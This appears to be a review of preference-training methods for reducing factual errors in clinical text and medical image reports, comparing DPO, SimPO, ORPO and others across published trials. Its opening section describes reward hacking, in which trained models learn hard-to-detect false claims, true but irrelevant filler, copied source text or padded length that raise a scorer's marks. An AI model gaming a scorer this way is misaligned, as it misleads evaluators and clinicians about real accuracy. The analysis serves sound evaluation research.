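Using the same scorer to rank the training pairs and evaluate the trained model can make training look more successful than it was. Suppose a scorer accepts 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If 70% of a model's claims are true, the model will score 75.5%. Training favours whatever the scorer accepts, so the model may learn to make false claims that are harder to detect. If the scorer then accepts 60% of the model's false claims, the score rises to 84.5%, even though still only 70% of its claims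 are true.

The experiments differ in how well they guard against this:

| Experiment | Ranked the training pairs | Graded the results | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers and biographies, 2023 | FactScore or model confidence | FactScore | Hired checkers, GPT-4 |
| Biography pilot, 2024 | FactScore | FactScore | None |
| Short Chinese questions, 2025 | Qwen2 or Baichuan1, with standard answers | GPT-4, with standard answers | Human review of the grader |
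| Atomic pairs, 2025 | FactScore and the model's own verdicts | FactScore and short-answer accuracy | None |
| F-DPO, 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Human review of a sample, TruthfulQA |
| Combined scorers, 2026 | Similarity and entailment | AlignScore and FactCC | GPT-4o-mini |

The medical test by Tian and colleagues gives an idea of how large the bias can be. FactScore, which had ranked the training pairs, measured a 27-point rise in the share of correct claims, while human checkers found an 18-point rise. For biographies, FactScore's results matched the human checkers' almost exactly. A scorer that works well on one kind of text may therefore exaggerate gains on another, and this is more likely with specialist text.

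Agreement between a grader and people on a sample is reassuring but does not remove the problem. F-DPO's judge had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, but it could still miss the same errors as the training labels because the same model produced both. Using a different scorer also gives only partial protection. AlignScore and the entailment scorer used by Ye and colleagues both test whether the source entails the summary, so they may well miss the same errors. The short Chinese questions are less vulnerable because every grader was given the correct answer.

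Scorers can also reward true but useless statements. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes "filler claims", which are correct but do not address the question. They appeared in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that answers at length, and one of the study's rewards rose with their number. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports a similar problem with reinforcement learning. When the reward did not include relevance, one model added so many general facts that a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. Adding relevance to the reward raised this to 54.4%, and the share of correct claims was still 23 points higher than the original model's.

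When a task has a source document, a model can most easily get a high score by copying it. According to *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), faithfulness rewards encourage this, and common defences only shift the problem elsewhere. A model that pasted sentences from a patient's record would be perfectly faithful but would not have summarised anything. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives a model fewer chances to learn such shortcuts than reinforcement learning, where it keeps writing new answers to be scored. But if copied or padded answers tend to win the original comparisons, DPO will teach the model to produce them.

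The same risk applies when clinical projects use a hallucination detector to choose their training pairs. A team can limit this risk by grading with a different kind of scorer and a different reference source, and by measuring relevance and copying as well as accuracy. People should also check a sample of answers from before and after training. Professional fact-checkers needed nine minutes to check a biography, and at that rate, checking 100 answers from each model would take about 30 hours.

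## Trials on clinical text

DPO has usually beaten SFT on clinical text, but most trials measured general output quality and did not count false statements. In the most careful count, SFT on doctors' own summaries nearly doubled a model's errors, while DPO on corrected versions of the model's drafts halved them. The two methods were trained on different summaries, so the result may reflect the training data as much as the loss function. Only one of the main trials on text included SimPO, and neither SimPO nor DPO was consistently better.

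### Five tasks, before and after DPO

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on datasets small enough for a single hospital to assemble. For each task they ran SFT, used a development set to pick the best model, trained it further with DPO and compared all the versions on separate test examples.

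In one task, the models had to distinguish a urinary tract infection from white cells in the urine without symptoms. Two others involved sorting real patient messages, one by urgency and the other by whether a doctor or a medical assistant should reply. The models also answered open-ended exam questions about diagnosis and treatment, and summarised synthetic discharge notes in two or three sentences.

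The sorting tasks use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model misses cases or flags too many. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference between SFT and DPO at least as large as the one observed if neither were better. Because there were five outcomes, the researchers counted only P values below 0.01 as significant.

| Task and measure | Training / test examples | Model | Before | SFT | SFT and DPO | P value |
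|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Urinary infection (F1) | 300 / 200 | Llama 3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| | | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | >0.99 |
| Who should reply (F1) | 1,300 / 200 | Llama 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | <0.001 |
| | | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 | <0.001 |
| Urgency (F1) | 1,300 / 200 | Llama 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | <0.001 |
| | | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | >0.99 |
| Exam questions (correct) | 4,095 / 410 | Llama 3 | 7% | 28% | 36% | 0.003 |
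| | | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% | 0.004 |
| Summaries (rating, 1 to 5) | 4,500 / 300 | Llama 3 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | <0.001 |
| | | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 | <0.001 |

DPO produced a significant gain in seven of the ten comparisons and took two to four times as much computing time as SFT. The paper reports Mistral's SFT score on the question of who should reply inconsistently, as 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results section.

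Only the exam questions come close to measuring factual errors. At least two doctors graded each answer, and they agreed on 97.2% of them. DPO gave Llama about 33 more correct answers out of 410 and Mistral about 29 more. These gains are useful, but both models were still wrong at least 60% of the time. The F1 scores measure classification errors. The summary ratings measure general quality, and nobody counted unsupported statements in the summaries. GPT-4 gave those ratings and had also written all the chosen summaries, while Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. A model could therefore have raised its rating by sounding more like GPT-4.

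### Do rejected answers bring deeper understanding?

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, which are enough to apply a clear rule such as the one for urinary infections. They think the rejected answers used in DPO help a model recognise more complex patterns, in a way that resembles better understanding.

Simpler explanations fit the results at least as well. After SFT, both models scored 0.97 or more on urinary infections, so DPO had almost nothing left to improve, regardless of the task's complexity. Urgency has no clear rule, so if DPO helps with such tasks, it should have improved Mistral's score there too, but the score fell slightly from 0.88.

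The rejected answers in the sorting tasks also contained no new information. If "urgent" is the right label and there are only two, "nonurgent" must be wrong, and SFT already lowers its probability by raising that of "urgent". DPO's gains on these tasks must therefore come from how it trains the model. The gains may partly reflect better tuning, since the researchers tried three values of β at each learning rate for DPO and SFT has no such setting. The DPO models also had a second stage of training. More SFT might not have produced the same gains, because the researchers chose the number of SFT steps by finding where validation error levelled off, but they did not test whether it would.

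In *MedLLM* (2026), DPO sharply widened the log-probability margin between correct and incorrect answers in a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters, but changed accuracy only a little. The paper concludes that DPO at this scale refines distinctions the model can already make and does not create new knowledge. This is a reason to doubt that DPO deepens a model's understanding. Larger models may gain more accuracy simply because they have more half-learned knowledge to refine.

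### The same replies with and without the rejected ones

The cleanest way to test whether rejected answers help is to train one model on the chosen answers alone and another on the full pairs. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *TD-DPO*, using Chinese dialogues in which a model acts as therapist to an autistic child. If the child says that excavators have wings, the therapist should repeat or simplify the question rather than agree or offer praise. Language models often agree or follow the child onto another subject.

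The researchers built 912 training pairs of very short replies. GPT-4.1 edited a model's reply as little as possible to turn a bad reply into a good one or the reverse. An expert removed pairs that broke the rules of the therapy. All the methods started from models already trained with SFT on real therapy dialogues. The table shows GPT-4.1's verdicts on 182 test cases. "Good" is the percentage of acceptable replies, and "false" is the percentage that affirmed a child's mistake. The remaining replies went off topic.

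| Further training | Llama 3 8B, good | False | Yi 1.5 9B, good | False | Qwen2.5 7B, good | False |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61.0 | 21.4 | 63.7 | 21.4 | 58.2 | 19.2 |
| SFT on chosen replies | 67.0 | 16.5 | 73.6 | 11.5 | 68.1 | 15.4 |
| DPO | 78.6 | 9.9 | 79.7 | 11.5 | 86.8 | 7.7 |
| SimPO | 83.0 | 11.0 | 80.2 | 11.5 | 77.5 | 13.7 |
| ORPO | 65.4 | 19.2 | 65.9 | 20.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 |

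The share of good replies was 6 to 19 points higher with DPO than with SFT on the same chosen replies, and 7 to 16 points higher with SimPO. Rejected answers therefore add something, as Savage and colleagues supposed, though it may not amount to understanding. The benefit was less consistent for affirming false statements, the outcome closest to factuality. For Yi, SFT did exactly as well as DPO and SimPO on this measure.

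A human expert also judged the replies, preferring SimPO on Llama by 10 replies out of 182 and on Yi by 6, but DPO on Qwen by 16. These results are too mixed to rank the two losses. By GPT-4.1's verdicts, models trained with SimPO always affirmed at least as many false statements as those trained with DPO, and where SimPO scored higher, it was because its models stayed on the subject more.

SimPO did produce clearly shorter and less repetitive replies than DPO on Qwen, the only model for which the paper reports these measures. After DPO, the average reply grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and repeated four-word sequences rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. SimPO's replies averaged 7.9 tokens, with 0.4% repetition. In one case the DPO model corrected the child about the excavator, then repeatedly asked "What type of machine is it?" Lai and colleagues traced the problem to a lower probability for the token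 that ends a reply.

In the earlier chat experiments, SimPO collapsed and DPO stayed stable. Reply length may explain why the clinical trials showed the opposite. The chosen replies averaged only 16 characters, and DPO may lose much of its protection against collapse at that length. They were also 27% longer than the rejected replies, and DPO has no length normalisation to offset the difference.

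Lai and colleagues fixed the repetition with their own variant of DPO. In the rejected reply, it doubles the weight of tokens that differ from the chosen reply and halves the weight of those the two share. The expert accepted between 89% and 93% of the resulting replies.

The other text trials left SimPO out. *LDP* (2025) also explored it, but for reports written from medical images.

### What doctors' summaries teach a model

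SFT on summaries written by doctors can teach a model to invent details. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, studied discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. The model's task was to summarize the "brief hospital course", a section that doctors write for colleagues, in plain language for the patient. Two senior medical students checked 100 doctor-written summaries against this section and found 286 statements that it did not support or, in 15 cases, contradicted. These included 52 unsupported conditions and 34 unsupported details about medication.

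Most of these statements were probably true. A doctor may know something that nobody recorded, take a fact from another part of the record or write after a last-minute change of treatment. The model's only input is the hospital course. If the doctor's summary gives a dose that this section omits, SFT trains the model to state a dose it wasn't given. In one example, a Llama 2 70B model trained on 100 such summaries generated an instruction to increase metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that appeared nowhere in its input.

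The students then removed or replaced the unsupported statements in the same 100 summaries. Training on the cleaned versions reduced errors by about 40%, from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary across 20 test patients, without any preference training. The number of missing key facts hardly changed (3.77 and 3.73). Labelling the 100 summaries took each student about 36 hours.

Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to use DPO on clinical text in *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*. They used doctors' original summaries as the chosen answers. The rejected answers were copies that ChatGPT had damaged by adding inessential details from the notes or leaving out essential ones. With 5,000 training notes and 128 test notes, DPO raised the factuality score GPT-4 gave Llama 2 7B from 6.35 after SFT to 6.65, and the score it gave GPT-2 from 5.09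 to 5.49. Medical students also ranked the DPO summaries as more factual.

Training on these pairs taught the models little about avoiding false statements. The students attributed most of the harmful edits to omissions, so the models mainly learned to be complete. The chosen summaries also came from the same hospital as those that Hegselmann and colleagues later checked, and probably contained many unsupported statements.

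### Learning from corrected drafts

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, avoided this problem by starting from the model's own drafts:

1. The model summarises the hospital course.
2. A hallucination detector marks passages that the source does not seem to support.
3. The model corrects or removes the marked passages, keeping any that turn out to be accurate.
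4. The detector checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until it finds nothing or reaches a fixed limit.
5. The revised summary becomes the chosen answer and the first draft the rejected one, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO.

The researchers tried two detectors. One was MedCat, which identifies medical concepts and flags those that appear in the summary but not in the source. The other was a language model with written instructions for finding errors.

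The trial tested Llama 3.1 8B on the 20-patient benchmark by Hegselmann and colleagues. Two clinicians, who did not know which model had written each summary, marked the errors independently and then settled their differences. Clinicians also rated quality from 1 to 5, including consistency (agreement with the source) and relevance (coverage of the key points).

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | All errors | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
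|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 21 | 8 | 29 | 4.08 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| SFT on doctors' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 3.03 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 | 3.85 | 4.25 | 4.58 | 4.20 |
| Revision with the prompted detector | 17 | 5 | 22 | 4.13 | 4.48 | 4.53 | 3.95 |
| DPO on pairs made with MedCat | 7 | 8 | 15 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.05 | 3.90 |

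After SFT, the model made 57 errors, or 2.85 per patient, almost exactly the 2.86 per summary in the doctors' own writing. The model seems to have learned to add unsupported details about as often as the doctors did. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medication details from 1 to 8. The summaries also became more fluent, so a reader would not have suspected errors from the style.

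DPO cut errors to 15, about half the untrained model's total. The relevance score also rose, so the drop in errors did not come from leaving out important points. The DPO model's summaries were less fluent than those from SFT or revision. Revision with the prompted detector had the best average quality, but it left more errors and needs several passes for every new summary.

The whole improvement came from unsupported statements, which fell from 21 to 7, while contradictions stayed at 8. A detector that matches concepts is poorly suited to finding contradictions. If a summary gives a pacemaker setting of 50 and the record gives 40, both texts mention a pacemaker, so matching concepts misses the error. Revision removed most contradictions even without a detector, probably because the model processed the source again alongside its draft. DPO did not transfer this ability to summaries written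 in one pass.

The drop in errors is more credible because clinicians did the grading, rather than the detector that had helped to make the pairs. It is still hard to say what the model learned from MedCat. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested a MedCat-based detector on generated summaries, only 3.4% of the passages it flagged were real errors, and it found only 20% of the errors. The setups may differ, but such a poor detector is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The instructions for revision also required the model to check the entire draft against the source and to prefer the source's exact terms, so DPO may have taught the model to stay closer to that wording. Training on pairs made by revision without a detector would help separate the two effects, but the paper reports neither this test nor a measure of copying.

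The gap between 57 errors and 15 also isn't a fair comparison of SFT and DPO, because the SFT model imitated doctors, whereas the DPO model learned from its own drafts and apparently started from the untrained version. The study did not test SFT on the revised summaries, which would probably have produced far fewer than 57 errors, given how much cleaner references helped Llama 2.

Twenty patients is also a very small sample. If errors occurred independently, a gap as large as that between 29 and 15 would arise by chance about one time in 20, and any clustering of errors in a few difficult cases weakens the evidence further. Marking errors is also uncertain. In the original benchmark, both annotators had independently found only 59% of the errors they finally agreed on in generated summaries. Errors also fell for two smaller models, from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 15 to 13 for Gemma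 3 4B, but only one clinician counted them.

### Rare diseases that training did not cover

Preference training can improve diagnosis for the diseases in its training data and worsen it for others. In *Multimodal integrated knowledge transfer to large language models through preference optimization*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B to list ten possible rare diseases from a short description of a patient. Another model, which also used photographs of patients' faces, ranked about 528 diseases for each training case. The chosen answer listed the ten diseases this model ranked most likely, with the true diagnosis placed first, and the rejected answer listed the ten it ranked least likely.

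The researchers call this approach MINT and mainly use it with ORPO, which needs no separate SFT stage. They compared it with SFT, with DPO after SFT, and with retrieval, which looks up disease descriptions and adds them to the prompt. The model's ten suggestions included the correct disease for 5.2% of the 386 test patients before training, 6.5% with retrieval, 37.5% after SFT, 38.5% after DPO and 53.0% after ORPO. The difference between DPO and SFT was about four patients.

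They then tested the models on 5,980 synthetic clinical notes, most of them about diseases that were not in the training data:

| Method | Familiar diseases, in top ten | Ranked first | New diseases, in top ten | Ranked first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 5.1% | 3.4% | 20.0% | 11.3% |
| Retrieval | 30.1% | 26.5% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| SFT | 46.4% | 14.7% | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| SFT and DPO | 61.0% | 26.6% | 9.5% | 7.7% |
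| ORPO | 66.9% | 47.6% | 10.5% | 7.0% |

On familiar diseases, both preference methods clearly beat SFT. Part of their advantage may come from the data, because the preference pairs included rankings from a model that had access to images of faces, while SFT used only the text records. ORPO was the weakest of the preference methods in the table of therapy results, so its success here does not make it a safe choice elsewhere.

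The paper's "hallucination-free accuracy" is a poor measure of false diagnoses. It checks whether a model followed the instructions and named real diseases, so a list of ten wrong diseases passes as long as they all exist. Every method scored at least 99.89% on the synthetic notes, including the untrained model, which usually missed the right diagnosis.

On new diseases, all three trained models did worse than the untrained one. Of the 396 new diseases, 377 appeared in neither the chosen nor the rejected lists, so training mainly pushed the model towards the diseases that the training data covered. SFT caused nearly the same drop as the preference methods, which suggests that the narrow range of diseases in the data did more harm than the choice of loss. Retrieval did best on new diseases because it supplies their descriptions when the model answers. Wang and colleagues propose combining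 retrieval with preference training but did not test this.

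## Trials on medical images, with expert review of errors

On medical images, DPO has scored about the same as SFT in the broadest automatic tests. The benefit was clearer in expert review, where one version of DPO made fewer severe mistakes about images than SFT did, although many mistakes became milder instead of disappearing. Nearly all of this work compares versions of DPO with each other or with SFT. Only one small study, on colonoscopy reports, includes SimPO.

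### Three ways to build a pair

In the broadest trial, Kim and colleagues tested nine versions of DPO on two medical models that read images, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, both built on language models with about 7 billion parameters. They drew 10,000 instructions from each model's training data and used the same instructions for SFT and to build the preference pairs for DPO.

When a prompt contains an image, a preference pair can differ in the answer, the image or both. Five of the nine versions changed only the answer. In two of them, GPT-4o inserted errors into the reference answer to make the rejected one. In another two, the model wrote the rejected answer after seeing a copy of the image covered in random noise. The researchers tried each kind of pair with and without an NLL term. The fifth version, IRPO, sampled 20 answers from the model and paired the one closest in wording to the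 reference with the one furthest from it. Its loss always includes an NLL term.

Two versions changed only the image. They kept one answer *y* and paired the original image *m<sub>w</sub>* with a copy *m<sub>l</sub>* that had noise over the whole picture or over medically important regions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m_w,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m_l,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m_l,x)}\right)$$

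A model cannot lower this loss by describing a normal chest whatever X-ray it receives, because the two terms stay equal. But like the ordinary DPO loss, this loss can fall while the correct answer becomes less probable with both images.

The last two versions changed both the answer and the image. One, mDPO, adds the image loss to ordinary DPO, along with a term that pushes the chosen answer's reward above a set level. The other, from *MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), contrasts the true answer given the original image with a false answer given the damaged one, and gives more weight to pairs with higher clinical relevance scores.

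### Scores on questions, captions and reports

The tests used 8,231 questions about images, 164 images to caption and 1,031 chest X-rays to report on. For captions and reports, Kim and colleagues measured completeness and contradiction against the reference text, counting a partly entailed statement as half towards completeness. The table gives LLaVA-Med's percentages.

| Training | Questions, correct | Captions, completeness | Captions, contradiction | Reports, completeness | Reports, contradiction |
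|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 38.7 | 9.1 | 19.6 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| SFT | 41.0 | 9.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| Inserted errors | 41.3 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| Inserted errors, with NLL term | 42.0 | 10.7 | 19.2 | 13.1 | 11.0 |
| Answers to noisy images | 39.0 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 17.7 | 12.0 |
| Answers to noisy images, with NLL term | 40.6 | 9.9 | 21.2 | 13.1 | 13.6 |
| IRPO | 39.0 | 9.1 | 19.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
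| Noise over the whole image | 40.0 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| Noise over key regions | 41.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| mDPO | 41.9 | 10.4 | 20.6 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| MMedPO | 40.1 | 11.4 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 12.7 |

Every version of DPO improved LLaVA-Med's answers to questions, but the best was only one point ahead of SFT. On HuatuoGPT-Vision, SFT raised accuracy from 49.1% to 51.9%, and the best version of DPO reached 53.2%. Across both models, DPO beat SFT at answering questions in 7 of 18 comparisons, tied in 1 and lost in 10. Longer training did not help DPO. When DPO used inserted errors, LLaVA-Med's accuracy fell from 41% after three epochs to 35% after five, while with SFT it stayed between 41% and 42%.

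No version was consistently best on captions and reports, and seven of the nine made LLaVA-Med's reports less complete. SFT also made them less complete, so the reference answers it shares with those versions may be a bigger cause than the loss. IRPO, which learned from the model's own answers, produced the most complete reports. That is consistent with the earlier factuality experiments, but training did almost as well with pairs in which the chosen answer was the reference and the rejected one was an answer to a noisy image. HuatuoGPT-Vision's report completeness stayed between 21.5% and 22.8% under every training method. Kim and colleagues say that many of the differences on captions and reports are no larger than the variation between runs.

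These results are much less favourable to MMedPO than those in the original paper. Zhu and colleagues reported average relative gains of 14.2% on questions and 51.7% on reports. They scored reports by word overlap with the reference, which rewards familiar phrasing as well as accuracy. SFT could also account for much of the improvement. On one set of chest X-rays, MMedPO raised LLaVA-Med's main overlap score from 14.6 to 23.5, but SFT alone reached 22.8, and SFT followed by MMedPO reached 24.0.

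The NLL term brought no consistent benefit. Across two kinds of pair, two models and five scores, adding it improved 11 of 20 results and worsened 9. Its clearest effect was on LLaVA-Med's captions, where contradictions rose from 13.9% to 19.2% with pairs built from inserted errors and from 11.6% to 21.2% with pairs built from answers to noisy images. Both results are close to SFT's 20.4%, so the term may have been strong enough to make training behave much like SFT.

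### What the reviewers found

Two reviewers examined the answers of four LLaVA-Med models to 40 caption cases and 40 report cases. They graded each misreading as severe or minor, depending on whether it could compromise a diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of cases.

| Training | Captions, severe | Captions, minor | Captions, none | Reports, severe | Reports, minor | Reports, none |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
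| None | 82.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 82.5 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| SFT | 85.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 |
| DPO, inserted errors | 50.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| MMedPO | 67.5 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 60.0 | 35.0 | 2.5 |

DPO with inserted errors cut the number of captions with severe misreadings from 33 of 40 to 20, while SFT left 34. (The paper's introduction gives the starting figure as 90%, but that is the share of captions with any misreading, severe or minor.) If the two sets of 40 were independent, a gap as wide as 33 to 20 would occur by chance about once in 500 trials. MMedPO's drop from 33 to 27 could easily be due to chance. DPO's improvement was also partial, since it left 13 fewer captions with severe misreadings but 9 more with minor ones, and only 4 more with none.

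For reports, DPO with inserted errors worsened the automatic scores, lowering completeness by almost five points and slightly increasing contradictions, but reviewers found fewer severe misreadings (23 cases, down from 33). Vaguer wording may explain both changes. Reports that named a location too broadly, such as "right lung" for "right lower lobe", rose from 9 to 22. A vague report is less likely to be dangerously wrong, but it also reproduces fewer of the reference's specific statements. SFT made reports just as vague, with 24 such cases, but left 31 severe misreadings.

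In captions, the untrained model mistook the type of image in 11 cases, for example by calling a pathology slide a clinical photograph. DPO reduced this to 5, while SFT left it at 11. Both methods roughly doubled the number of captions that named the wrong body part, from 6 to 11 after DPO and 12 after SFT. A single accuracy score would not have shown that DPO reduced one type of error while increasing another.

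### Pairs aimed at known errors

Kim and colleagues then built pairs around the four kinds of error in the review: the wrong type of image, the wrong side or position, the wrong body part, and a location that is too broad. They used keyword lists to find training answers that mentioned such a detail, and GPT-4o changed only that detail to make the rejected answer. For the rejected image, they looked for a real one that differed in the same detail, such as a scan with disease on the left instead of the right.

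They trained LLaVA-Med on 10,000 of these examples with three losses, which contrasted the answers, the images or both. Accuracy on questions was 45.5%, 45.6% and 45.4%, respectively. The best result was 4.6 points above SFT and 3.6 points above the best earlier version of DPO. Since the three losses performed almost identically, the gain probably came from the choice of errors.

| Questions about | Before training | SFT | Best earlier DPO | Targeted pairs |
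|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Type of image | 49.8% | 56.2% | 63.6% | 69.4% |
| Side or position | 26.6% | 30.2% | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Body part | 40.3% | 43.2% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Exact location | 10.0% | 14.2% | 14.9% | 20.9% |

The model still got almost two thirds of the questions about side or position wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an old general-purpose model, scored 58.1% on the full set of questions, so a better starting model would have helped more than any of these training methods. The targeted pairs were tested only on questions, so it is unknown whether they would reduce severe misreadings in a full report.

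### Chest X-ray reports without new human labels

Hospitals hold large numbers of X-rays with reports by radiologists. Hein and colleagues used these to rank a model's reports without new human judgments. Their model, CheXagent, had already been through SFT. It wrote four reports for each of 80,000 examples, and an automatic scorer compared them with the radiologist's report. The highest- and lowest-scoring of the four became a pair. The researchers tried two scorers: GREEN, a language model that evaluates radiology reports, and BERTScore, a general measure of similarity between texts.

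The researchers compared DPO with four other losses. Length-controlled DPO weakens the training signal from pairs whose chosen answer is longer. IPO sets a fixed target for the gap between the chosen and rejected answers and penalises overshooting it. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, so it can use unpaired data. ORPO includes a supervised term and uses no reference model.

The table gives the average report length, first for the settings with the best GREEN score and then for those with the best score after correcting for length. The findings score, from 0 to 100, measures how well a report agrees with the radiologist's on up to 14 findings, such as fractures or fluid around the lungs.

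| Loss | Words, best GREEN | Words, length-corrected | Findings score, GREEN pairs | Findings score, BERTScore pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None beyond SFT | 55.8 | 55.8 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| Length-controlled DPO | 111.5 | 53.5 | 48.1 | 53.0 |
| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 | 51.5 | 53.1 |

KTO ranked first with both scorers but took 2.2 times as long to train as DPO. The order of the other losses depended on the scorer. With BERTScore pairs, all five losses scored within 1.6 points of each other, and each was run only once, so the ranking is uncertain. The choice of scorer mattered more than the choice of loss, as BERTScore pairs gave a higher findings score than GREEN pairs for every loss.

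DPO can greatly amplify a small difference in length. In the GREEN pairs, chosen reports were only 7% longer than rejected ones, but DPO's reports grew to 2.5 times their original length. Most of the added text was repetition, which the GREEN score did not penalise enough. The researchers' correction divides the score by the report's length relative to the radiologist's whenever the report is longer:

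$$\text{corrected GREEN}=\frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\text{relative length},\,1)}$$

Choosing settings by the corrected score limited DPO's growth in length to 23%, with no change to the pairs or the loss.

The gain was smaller on CheXagent-2, a stronger model that started with a findings score of 55.1. DPO with GREEN pairs raised the score to 56.4, but DPO with BERTScore pairs did not raise it. Hein and colleagues compared each trained model with its SFT starting point, not with a model given more SFT. Their results show that preference training can improve a model after SFT, but some of the gain may come from the extra training.

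### Rewarding the words that decide a diagnosis

DPO gives each answer a single reward and applies the same pair weight to every token. Decisive clinical words therefore get no more weight than filler, even when two reports differ only in "left" and "right" and that word determines which is correct. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* that this limits medical DPO.

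The researchers used three trained models to score the same correct chest X-ray reports, and recorded which model had raised the probability of the medical words most. DPO came first in 14% of reports, MMedPO in 27% and the researchers' own method, FIRE-MPO, in 59%. Chance would give each 33%. On the remaining words, DPO came first most often, at 36%. These figures compare the models with each other, so the 14% is not the share of DPO's reward that went to medical words.

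The researchers also found that using reference answers as the chosen ones teaches the model style. The references were often shorter than the model's own answers, and the model learned to match their length during DPO training. Its reward accuracy rose, but its medical accuracy did not. This is a milder form of the collapse in the factuality experiments, where the chosen and rejected answers came from different sources.

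FIRE-MPO starts from the model's own answer and edits only the clinically important words, turning a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. It then calculates the reward from those words alone:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta_S(y_w\mid m)-\Delta_S(y_l\mid m)]\big)-0.1\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta_S(y_l\mid m')-\Delta_S(y_w\mid m')]\big)+0.01\,K$$

Here Δ<sub>*S*</sub> is the change in log-probability since training began, summed only over the words that differ. *K* is a penalty for moving away from the reference model's token probabilities. The image *m*′ is a copy of *m* with noise over the area the question concerns. Training reverses the preference for *m*′ so that the model does not give the right answer when the evidence is hidden.

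That reversal could teach a model to make false claims about poor scans, because the answer it favours for a damaged image is a false statement rather than an admission that the image is unclear. The benefit was also small. Adding the reversed pairs raised the average score from 69.3 to 69.7 and slightly lowered the score for reports.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, offer a safer design. They too keep the model's wording and correct only the clinical facts, but for the reversed preference they search the training data for a real image that matches the model's incorrect report. The report is true of that image, so the model is never trained to prefer a false statement.

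On HuatuoGPT-Vision, FIRE-MPO averaged 69.7 over two sets of questions and one set of X-ray reports, compared with 64.5 for DPO and 61.2 before training. On the general model Qwen3-VL-4B, FIRE-MPO scored 67.4, while DPO scored 62.7, slightly below the starting point of 63.2. The main comparison doesn't include SFT, so it can't show whether these methods beat SFT on the same data.

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues also trained HuatuoGPT-Vision with every combination of three kinds of pair and three losses. The table gives the model's scores on one set of questions.

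| Pairs | DPO loss | MMedPO loss | FIRE-MPO loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both answers in the reference style | 62.0 | 63.0 | 63.8 |
| MMedPO pairs | 63.4 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| Edits to the model's own answers | 64.3 | 66.3 | 68.1 |

Better pairs raised DPO's score by 2.3 points without a change to the loss, and the new loss added another 3.8. Removing the new loss's penalty term, *K*, lowered the score for X-ray reports from 80.7 to 58.4. Rewarding only a few words lets the rest of the answer change unchecked, so a developer who tried the same idea with SimPO would probably need to add a similar penalty.

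### SimPO on colonoscopy reports

*LDP* describes the one direct comparison of DPO and SimPO on medical images. The researchers collected 2,314 colonoscopy images with descriptions from 27 patients and kept a fifth for testing. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on the rest with LoRA, applying each loss after the same SFT. Doctors rated the reports from 1 to 10. DPO scored 7.2, SimPO and SFT 6.7, and ORPO 6.6.

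The ratings rest on four selected cases, far too few to rank the loss functions. Accuracy made up only 40% of the rating, and completeness, terminology and usability made up the rest. In the training pairs, the chosen reports came from doctors and the rejected ones from the model before fine-tuning, so the DPO-trained model may have gained points by sounding more professional.

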